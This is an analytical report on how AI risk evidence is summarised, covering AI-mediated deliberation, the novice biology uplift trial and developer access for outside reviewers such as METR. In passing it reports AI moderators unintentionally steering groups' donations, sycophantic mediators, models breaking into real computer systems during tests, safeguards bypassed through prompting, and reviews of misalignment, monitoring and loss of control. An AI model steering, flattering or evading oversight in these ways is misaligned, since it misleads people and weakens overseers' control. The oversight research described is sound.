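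The figure would have been 50% if participants had no preference, so the AI had a modest lead. Participants found its statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. The AI's and the humans' statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position, which matters most in a text about disputed evidence.

Google DeepMind has since tested AI moderators in live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people five minutes to discuss how to divide $7,200 of real money between charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over where it went. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people tried two styles of AI moderation and a discussion with no moderator.

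AI moderation did not significantly increase agreement, but there was hardly any room for improvement because the median group already agreed completely after talking. People still preferred the AI moderators. Many said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, but they took turns as unevenly as before. The smaller experiment compared models. People preferred the ones from Google and OpenAI, which wrote about five times as many words as the three humans combined, to a terser model from Anthropic.

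The AI moderators also changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with one style of moderation and 3.8 points lower with the other. Parisi and colleagues think the model caused this unintentionally by repeatedly restating participants' proposals, which can make an unusual proposal look more serious. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so other researchers should repeat it. In a panel on AI risk, the same kind of restatement could make one member's extreme estimate the focus of the debate.

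Some newer proposals would reduce human involvement further. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return to a discussion even when AI mediates it, and suggests AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could help a city consult a million residents. It is less suitable for an agreed summary, because a scientist's AI representative accepting the text is no evidence that the scientist accepts it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should support human judgement without replacing it, and would evaluate such systems by how well informed and representative the discussion is.

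### Agreement on opinions and agreement on facts

People discussing whether to raise the minimum wage are partly looking for a position they can all accept, so their approval is a good test of a proposed statement. But a group can unanimously endorse something false, so approval is a poor test of a factual claim.

The Habermas Machine searches for statements that participants will endorse. Suppose three panel members believe that current AI systems could evade shutdown outside the laboratory, and two believe they could not. A mediator of this kind might propose "Evidence on this question is still emerging". All five could endorse that statement whatever the evidence showed.

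*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the "common ground" an AI mediator seeks consists of statements people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. It also describes another possible output, a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which is much closer to an agreed summary. Developers could aim for this by training the mediator to predict instead whether each side considers its own view fairly described.

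Other designs try to help people judge facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate could guide biased judges towards the truth. Two AI systems argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change in front of people with strong prior beliefs, and the researchers found that the debate helped. They could measure this because they knew which claims were true, but nobody can yet know whether a forecast of catastrophe is true.

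AI can also help opponents design an experiment. Mellers and colleagues used language models to extract and organise the claims of two camps of psychologists and to draft experiments to test them. The camps agreed to study how people judge the proportion of minority faces in a display. They disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. The researchers refined the AI's designs and ran two experiments, which showed that people overestimate it more in that case. The camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged.

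This is a better outcome than the AI forecasters reached in 2023, but the experimental results probably explain most of the difference. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with an adversarial collaboration without AI. In disputes about AI risk, language models might be most useful for finding the few questions that an experiment could answer, such as whether a given safeguard stops a given attack.

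### Whether a developer's model can mediate a dispute about AI risk

A language model could plausibly serve as an impartial observer in the dispute over minority faces, because no AI company has a stake in how people count faces. But the company that trained the mediator does have a stake in a dispute about AI risk. For example, Google DeepMind, whose researchers built the Habermas Machine, would be affected by any regulation that followed from an alarming summary.

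The company would not have to intend bias; probably nobody at Google wanted less money to go to the Global Fund for Women. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews the argument that a mediator's training data, goal and method of combining opinions all reflect choices about what a discussion is for. Enríquez and colleagues add the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic mediator might favour the members who write most, or the organisers who wrote its instructions.

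This kind of bias is also hard to detect. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations by comparing many groups with and without an AI moderator, but an assessment body writes only one report and has nothing to compare it with. Its members' satisfaction would not reveal the bias either, since participants in the charity experiment liked the moderators that were steering them.

Replacing Google's model with a competitor's would help only a little. The leading developers have different products but face many of the same laws, and their models may share assumptions because they were trained on much of the same text. A model that an independent institute can inspect and run itself would be better, although a company will usually have trained it.

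Human moderators can also sway a group, as the students' votes showed when a moderator took sides. A fair comparison therefore treats both human and AI moderators as imperfect. The AI has one advantage, which is that organisers can test it in several ways by running it again on the same material.

- They can give the same evidence and opinions to models from several developers and look for differences between the drafts.
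- They can replace the developers' names with "Company A" and "Company B" and check whether the wording about their products changes.
- They can swap the order in which the two sides' arguments appear.
- They can ask the most and least worried members to mark the AI's account of their own case.

If all the models share a bias, only the last of these tests is likely to reveal it, and only if the members know their case well and read carefully.

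Saving money is a weak reason for a small expert panel to risk using an AI mediator. Professional moderators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to Alsobay and colleagues. An international report could afford that for the few sessions on its most disputed findings.

The panel could still give AI the tasks whose results its members can easily check. A language model could list every claim each side makes, with the passage it comes from, or search a draft for contradictions. It would probably have found that the UN panel's report gives two versions of the same employment statistic. Members would find it much harder to check a model's decisions about which disagreements belong in the summary, or the sentences it proposes to settle them. For AI risk, a person both sides have chosen should do that work.

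## One disputed question in several summaries: AI and biological weapons

Several publications assess whether AI models make it easier for non-experts to cause biological harm. They include a report by a committee of the US National Academies, both international AI assessments, a survey of an expert panel, and reports from the companies that build the models. They rely on overlapping evidence but use different procedures, and their conclusions at first seem to contradict each other.

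### Test scores and a laboratory trial

Part of the concern comes from tests of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests relevant to biological weapons. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a written test cannot show whether a beginner could use an AI system's advice in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stand in for work an attacker might need to do. All the participants could search the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters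 that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The partial results were more favorable to AI. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, which means growing cells outside the body, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

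Participants who had access to AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What a null result of this size can rule out

The trial found no significant difference on the core tasks, but there may still have been one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

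The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were only nine successes in total. They calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (here, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

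The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the rate for the core tasks by 1.32. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the result makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit look very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

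Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column below shows one median divided by the other, which is only a rough guide to the benefit each group expected.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
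| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial clearly refutes the prediction that 27% of novices would succeed with AI, but it is consistent with the prediction that AI would roughly double their chances, because a 2.3-fold increase lies inside the trial's interval.

Parry and colleagues note that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists mainly erred by overestimating beginners, both with and without AI. The relative benefit they expected from AI was the smallest of any group's and almost the same as the combined model's estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists, this may be luck.

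The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial, which were easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to examine. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

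### How each source worded the claim

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) resulted from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the Department of Defense helped pay for it. It is a "consensus study", in which a committee of experts publishes a single text as its joint position. Unlike the two international AI assessments, such a study can include recommendations, and this one includes several for named government agencies.

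The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) gives estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Developers set capability thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model may have crossed one.

| Source and date | Procedure | Wording, in brief | Stated confidence | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
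| National Academies, March 2025 | Committee consensus | No available biological AI tool can design a virus from scratch | Firm about the present | None in the summary |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey, 2025 | Median of separate answers | Yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains certain abilities | A probability | Members need not agree |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Company decision | Some models might meaningfully help novices | Could not rule it out | Internal, if any |
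| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Chair decides | AI gives relevant information, but evidence of real-world help is mixed | "Substantial uncertainty" | Opposing views in the text, without names |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5, June 2026 | Company decision | Treated as able to help with known weapons, but not judged able to help enough with new ones | Second judgement "much less clear" than before | Internal, if any |
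| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Broad consensus | AI is lowering the expertise needed, to an unknown extent | No confident conclusion | None |

An adviser who read only the wording column could conclude that experts are hopelessly divided. But the sources were often answering different questions.

### Different software and different harms

The National Academies committee studied specialised tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It concluded that the specialised tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. That conclusion provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could coach a beginner through laboratory work. Someone who quotes the committee to dismiss Anthropic's warnings about Claude is applying a finding about one kind of software to another. The committee also states that its report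 is "not intended to be a threat assessment".

The survey's 0.3% is the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, with or without AI. The institute's later survey about the laboratory trial explicitly counted accidents as "human-caused". The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is more relevant because it reflects how much risk the experts thought AI could add. One condition for the higher figure was that AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. One model has already beaten 94% of individual specialists at such work, so that condition no longer seems remote.

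The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treats Mythos 5 as having reached Anthropic's lower threshold but not its higher one. These two verdicts do not conflict either, because the lower threshold concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while the higher one concerns new weapons.

The higher threshold has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer text requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could give a moderately resourced team a lot of help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so verdicts from before and after the change cannot safely be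 compared. This matters for Mythos 5 because Anthropic says that, without safeguards, the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Even if everyone studied the same model and the same weapon, they would need to agree on how much help is significant. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as a meaningful benefit for novices. An assessment body could settle this by setting a threshold, such as a doubling of the share of novices who complete a given set of tasks.

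### When the evidence was collected

The National Academies committee held its public meetings between August and October 2024. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that researchers had used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The committee's sentence about designing viruses was correct when written but went out of date in less than a year.

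The committee had prepared for this by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies list developments that should trigger a new assessment. One example was AI that could predictably generate a new working virus. AI assessments could include similar triggers, so that a reader who sees one in the news knows the old conclusion needs checking.

The laboratory trial appeared fifteen days after Bengio and colleagues published their report. They do mention an unfinished study of novices, which was almost certainly the same trial, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund both. They wrote that, on the evidence they had, AI seemed to provide "substantially more" help than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this, and the trial, which was larger, did not confirm it.

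The UN panel published its report more than four months after the trial, so it could have taken the results into account. The report says, "Studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold". The sentence cites no studies. However, it appears in a list of subjects on which the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, and it goes on to say that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A more accurate summary would have been that AI does very well on written tests, while the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit but was too small to exclude a substantial one.

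### Who could see the results

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than in most AI disputes. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers might break national security laws or international treaties if they studied AI assistance with real weapons or published the results. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, and developers sometimes withhold results altogether. The National Academies committee used no classified information.

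Developers can see their own unpublished tests, so a developer's warning might rest on better evidence than an academic body has. It might also reflect greater caution about the same evidence, and outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published in September 2026, shows the limits of the public evidence. The review agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably had not reached the higher threshold. But it found that Anthropic's determination depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing the model's ability to help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of these risks, although it had given outsiders access to the model to assess other risks.

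### Who has to prove what

The sharpest apparent conflict is between the laboratory trial and developers' 2025 decisions, because both involve some of the same models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in case it could help people make weapons. That summer, participants in the trial used Opus 4 and gained no significant advantage on the core tasks.

Both conclusions are valid readings of the same kind of evidence. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 includes 1, so a scientist who wants proof of an effect reports no significant difference. But it also includes 2.5, so a company that wants proof of safety keeps its safeguards.

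The developers were fairly open about their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues quote OpenAI describing its safeguards as a "precautionary approach" adopted without "definitive evidence". Anthropic's testing had not shown that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but the company could not rule out that more testing would. Google DeepMind added protections after one of its models set off an early warning, which the company had designed to trigger before a model reached the threshold.

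When Anthropic said in 2026 that it "treats" Mythos 5 as having an ability, it was announcing a decision about safeguards. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make biological weapons. A summary that said "Anthropic has found that Mythos 5 enables novices to build weapons" would misreport a precaution as a finding.

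Decision rules also shaped the other texts. The UN panel's members sought broad consensus on a single text, and they published a sentence whose two halves will satisfy worried and unworried readers respectively. Bengio could present the two positions separately. His report says that some experts think AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does, while others see equipment, materials and complex procedures as serious remaining barriers. This is more useful because readers can ask what evidence each side has.

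The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, went further in 2026 by naming someone who holds one of the views. It quotes the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna as saying, "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." Readers can therefore judge her expertise and see exactly what she was talking about. Her remark does not answer the worry about novices, because a novice following existing instructions would not need a brand-new idea.

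### Disagreements that remain

Some disputes remain even when everyone is discussing the same software, harm and standard of proof. One is about how much the need for practical skill protects against misuse. Many experts think beginners will fail without hands-on teaching, however good their written instructions are. The trial partly supports both sides. Most participants failed to complete the full set of core tasks, but more than half of those without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without hands-on teaching.

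Experts also disagree about whether AI would mainly turn novices into a threat or mainly save time for people who already have the skills. The trial included only novices, so it cannot show which is right. Governments might restrict what the public can ask a chatbot in the first case, and watch a smaller number of trained people more closely in the second.

The two international assessments also differ in substance, although Bengio helps to lead both. The earlier one calls the evidence of real-world help "mixed", while the later one, from the UN, says that studies show a falling need for expertise. Both statements concern the present and cover people acting outside governments. The UN text is more confident, even though the main new study published between the two had a null result. New models had also appeared, which could justify more concern, but the UN sentence does not mention them.

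Trials can't show how much uncertainty should justify restrictions, because that is a question of values. A company will limit some harmless research if it requires proof of safety, but it may act too late if it waits for proof of harm. An agreed summary can state which standard each party uses.

More evidence could narrow the factual disputes, though the forecasters' reaction to the trial suggests that progress will be slow. Parry and colleagues shared the results with 65 of their 77 respondents and surveyed them again. Thirty left their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may just have moved toward the group's view.

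The respondents also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists would all become more worried if more novices succeeded, which makes this a better crux than most of those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The respondents did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

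A repeat with the same number of people would probably be large enough to detect a jump from 5% to 25%. If it found only a small difference, the two sides could still disagree about whether AI doubles a novice's chances.

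## AI developers as participants and as holders of the evidence

Some of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from developers' unpublished tests, so companies can influence an agreed summary even if they write none of it. In other cases they help write the text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows what happens when developers help with the drafting, and a series of outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports shows what happens when a developer holds the evidence.

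### A thousand participants and thirteen experts

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but states many of these duties in broad terms. A voluntary code of practice sets out steps that companies can take to comply. Its drafters had to decide which dangers were serious enough to name. Anyone who summarises the evidence on AI risk must make the same decision, though the code itself is not such a summary.

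The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, who started work in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The experts chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards while preparing the first full edition of his report.

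There were about 77 participants for each expert, so a place in a smaller meeting was valuable. Model providers had one in separate workshops with the chairs, which the Commission announced before the drafting began. It gave the reason that the code's duties would fall mainly on the providers, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants.

### How the list of risks changed

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May 2025 but came out in July, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Each version named "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

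| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Optional | No separate entry |
| Automated AI research | Named | No separate entry | No separate entry |

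The third draft let companies decide whether to assess discrimination. The final code partly reversed this. It still names only four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories also have to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

There was a legal argument for moving discrimination off the main list. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most powerful models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. Someone who accepts that argument can support the change regardless of what any company wanted.

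The final code treats automated AI research as an ability that can contribute to other risks. By late 2026, automated AI research had become one of the industry's main worries, and the testing organisation METR was investigating it at Anthropic. The first list was arguably a better guide to this concern than the final code.

### The complaint of privileged access

On 30 April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of weakening the code. They based their report on interviews and lobbying papers, and said the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", Euronews reported. One of the papers came from Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes Meta calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU had also written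 to the Commission objecting to the code.

In June, the groups made a second complaint, this time to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups also claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

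Nobody disputes that the provider workshops took place. The Commission can reasonably argue that drafters need to know what is technically feasible, and that the companies' engineers know this best. But if a company tells the chairs in a small meeting that a test is not feasible, an academic who could have contradicted the claim may learn of it only afterwards, and only if the minutes record it.

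Showing that the access changed the text is harder. Meta's paper is good evidence of what Meta wanted, and the next draft reduced what companies were expected to do about discrimination. But the chairs may have been responding to the companies, to the American government or to the legal argument, and comparing the drafts cannot show which. The campaigners could make a stronger case if the Commission had published every comment with the drafters' reply, as the IPCC does.

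### Why a voluntary code gives companies leverage

Companies would have had influence over the code even without separate workshops, because a voluntary code achieves little if no leading developer signs it. The chairs knew throughout their ten months of work that these companies could refuse to sign. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

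Most of them signed the code of practice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as did Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

Meta's refusal shows that lobbying did not get the company everything it wanted. The final code also limits what developers can do. For example, they must identify and respect copyright holders' objections when they collect training material from the web, according to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2025). But lobbying can weaken a text even when a company loses several arguments.

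Bengio's report avoids most of this problem because it doesn't need any company to sign it. An assessment body that wanted developers to endorse its summary, perhaps to show that they find it fair, would give them the same leverage they had over the EU code. Publishing first and asking for endorsements afterwards would be safer.

### Agreeing with Anthropic for different reasons

Developers have power because they can refuse to sign a summary and can withhold evidence that its independent drafters need to see. Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its evidence than most developers have, so its dealings with METR show both what such access can achieve and where it falls short.

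Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks from its models, including whether models with unintended goals (misalignment) could cause a catastrophe. Its contents list gives eight claims in support of a low estimate of that risk, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

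*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. It suggested changes, which the reviewers say did not alter their conclusions.

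Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they trusted Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The difference in reasons matters. Suppose a company and a reviewer both estimate the risk from a model by multiplying three probabilities (the numbers below are invented).

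| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is seriously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| It is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An adviser who saw only the last row would conclude that the company and the reviewer agree. If the next model is more capable and the reviewer raises 1% to 50%, the company's figure, the reviewer's estimate rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, while the company's stays at 0.1%. They had disagreed about alignment and safeguards all along, but the earlier model's weakness hid the disagreement.

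A summary should therefore report each side's reasons even when their conclusions match. For Anthropic's models, it could state that both the company and METR considered the risk low in July 2026, but that METR based its judgement mainly on capability limits that future models may not have.

### How withheld material changed the judgement

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

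Two weeks later, METR published a separate investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This investigation had far more access, with Anthropic providing test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

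METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

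METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about conflicting evidence, which another competent group might have read differently. If a company redacted a single decisive measurement, readers would only have to trust that the reviewer copied the number correctly.

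Anthropic's public wording about how much AI was speeding up its research was more definite than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

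Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair description of 1.97, but it would be equally fair for 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most members of the public could not have challenged the wording, because they did not have the number behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the related part of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

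### Outsiders who cannot show their reasons

A reviewer who sees only public material can show readers all of it but may miss the best evidence, while access to confidential material can lead to a better conclusion that the reviewer may be unable to explain. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review when METR had only the internal risk report, but it redacted most of the best evidence when METR had seen much more.

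Redaction seriously limits agreement, because the people a summary most needs to persuade are the least likely to take a reviewer's word. Someone who considers METR alarmist can dismiss its finding that Anthropic is accelerating, while someone who thinks METR is too close to the companies can dismiss its finding that the risk is low. Neither can see the redacted evidence that might persuade them.

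Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut at the time. Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest both favored redaction, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each had.

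Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued for the opposite approach six weeks before the redacted assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she says that companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that investigators were not lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

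Cotra thinks companies need published details to copy one another's safety methods, while McCandlish fears they will copy whatever makes research faster. Each is probably right about a different kind of detail. A description of how a company monitors its models mainly helps others monitor theirs, but a description of which research tasks AI has taken over may mainly help them speed up their own research. This suggests that companies should have to justify redactions about safeguards more fully than redactions about research methods.

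Outside assessments of AI developers can also be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their operators' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR also investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Cotra says that anyone who carefully reads that investigation can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR kept its prompts and code private.

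### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies had relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards for the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model was generally at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following their developer's rules when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but that in some tests their safeguards were easier to bypass through prompting than o3's.

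AI companies could agree on the results of such tests and still disagree about how to rank the models. When OpenAI tested whether models invent facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more false answers. A doctor who wants to avoid errors might prefer a model that declines more often, while a student who wants some help with every question might prefer one that usually answers.

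These tests had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to METR's investigation of Anthropic. The testers saw little beyond the models' behaviour, but they could publish much of what they found, and outsiders with paid access could try similar tests. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to be lenient, because the company they are testing is writing about them at the same time. Each company also used tests it had developed largely on its own models, so neither set was a neutral standard.

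The exchange also depended on goodwill between two competitors. Either could stop producing the evidence, so an assessment body cannot plan a yearly report around it. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, though it promised to keep access open for safety tests.

### Guaranteed access

Access has so far varied between reviews. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft critique by one of the company's teams, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A year later, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report. Standing rules on access would at least let readers know what to expect.

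Anthropic announced such rules in October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was redacted. The employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

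METR's position is unusual. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. This requirement matters for the dispute about biological weapons because SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological risks. If it publishes a favourable review, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

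Preparing for an outside review can itself lead a developer to find new evidence. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

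The developer still chooses its reviewer, a concern that experts raised about both Anthropic and OpenAI, as NDTV reported. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism, even if the developer can't veto the text. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the reviewers. Companies might then volunteer less evidence, so the public body would also need the power to demand it.

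### Publishing the reviewer's dissent

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows that published criticism can have an effect. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence changed its view.

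In May, METR (2026) released its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the update anticipated. Readers can therefore see both the objection and what happened to it.

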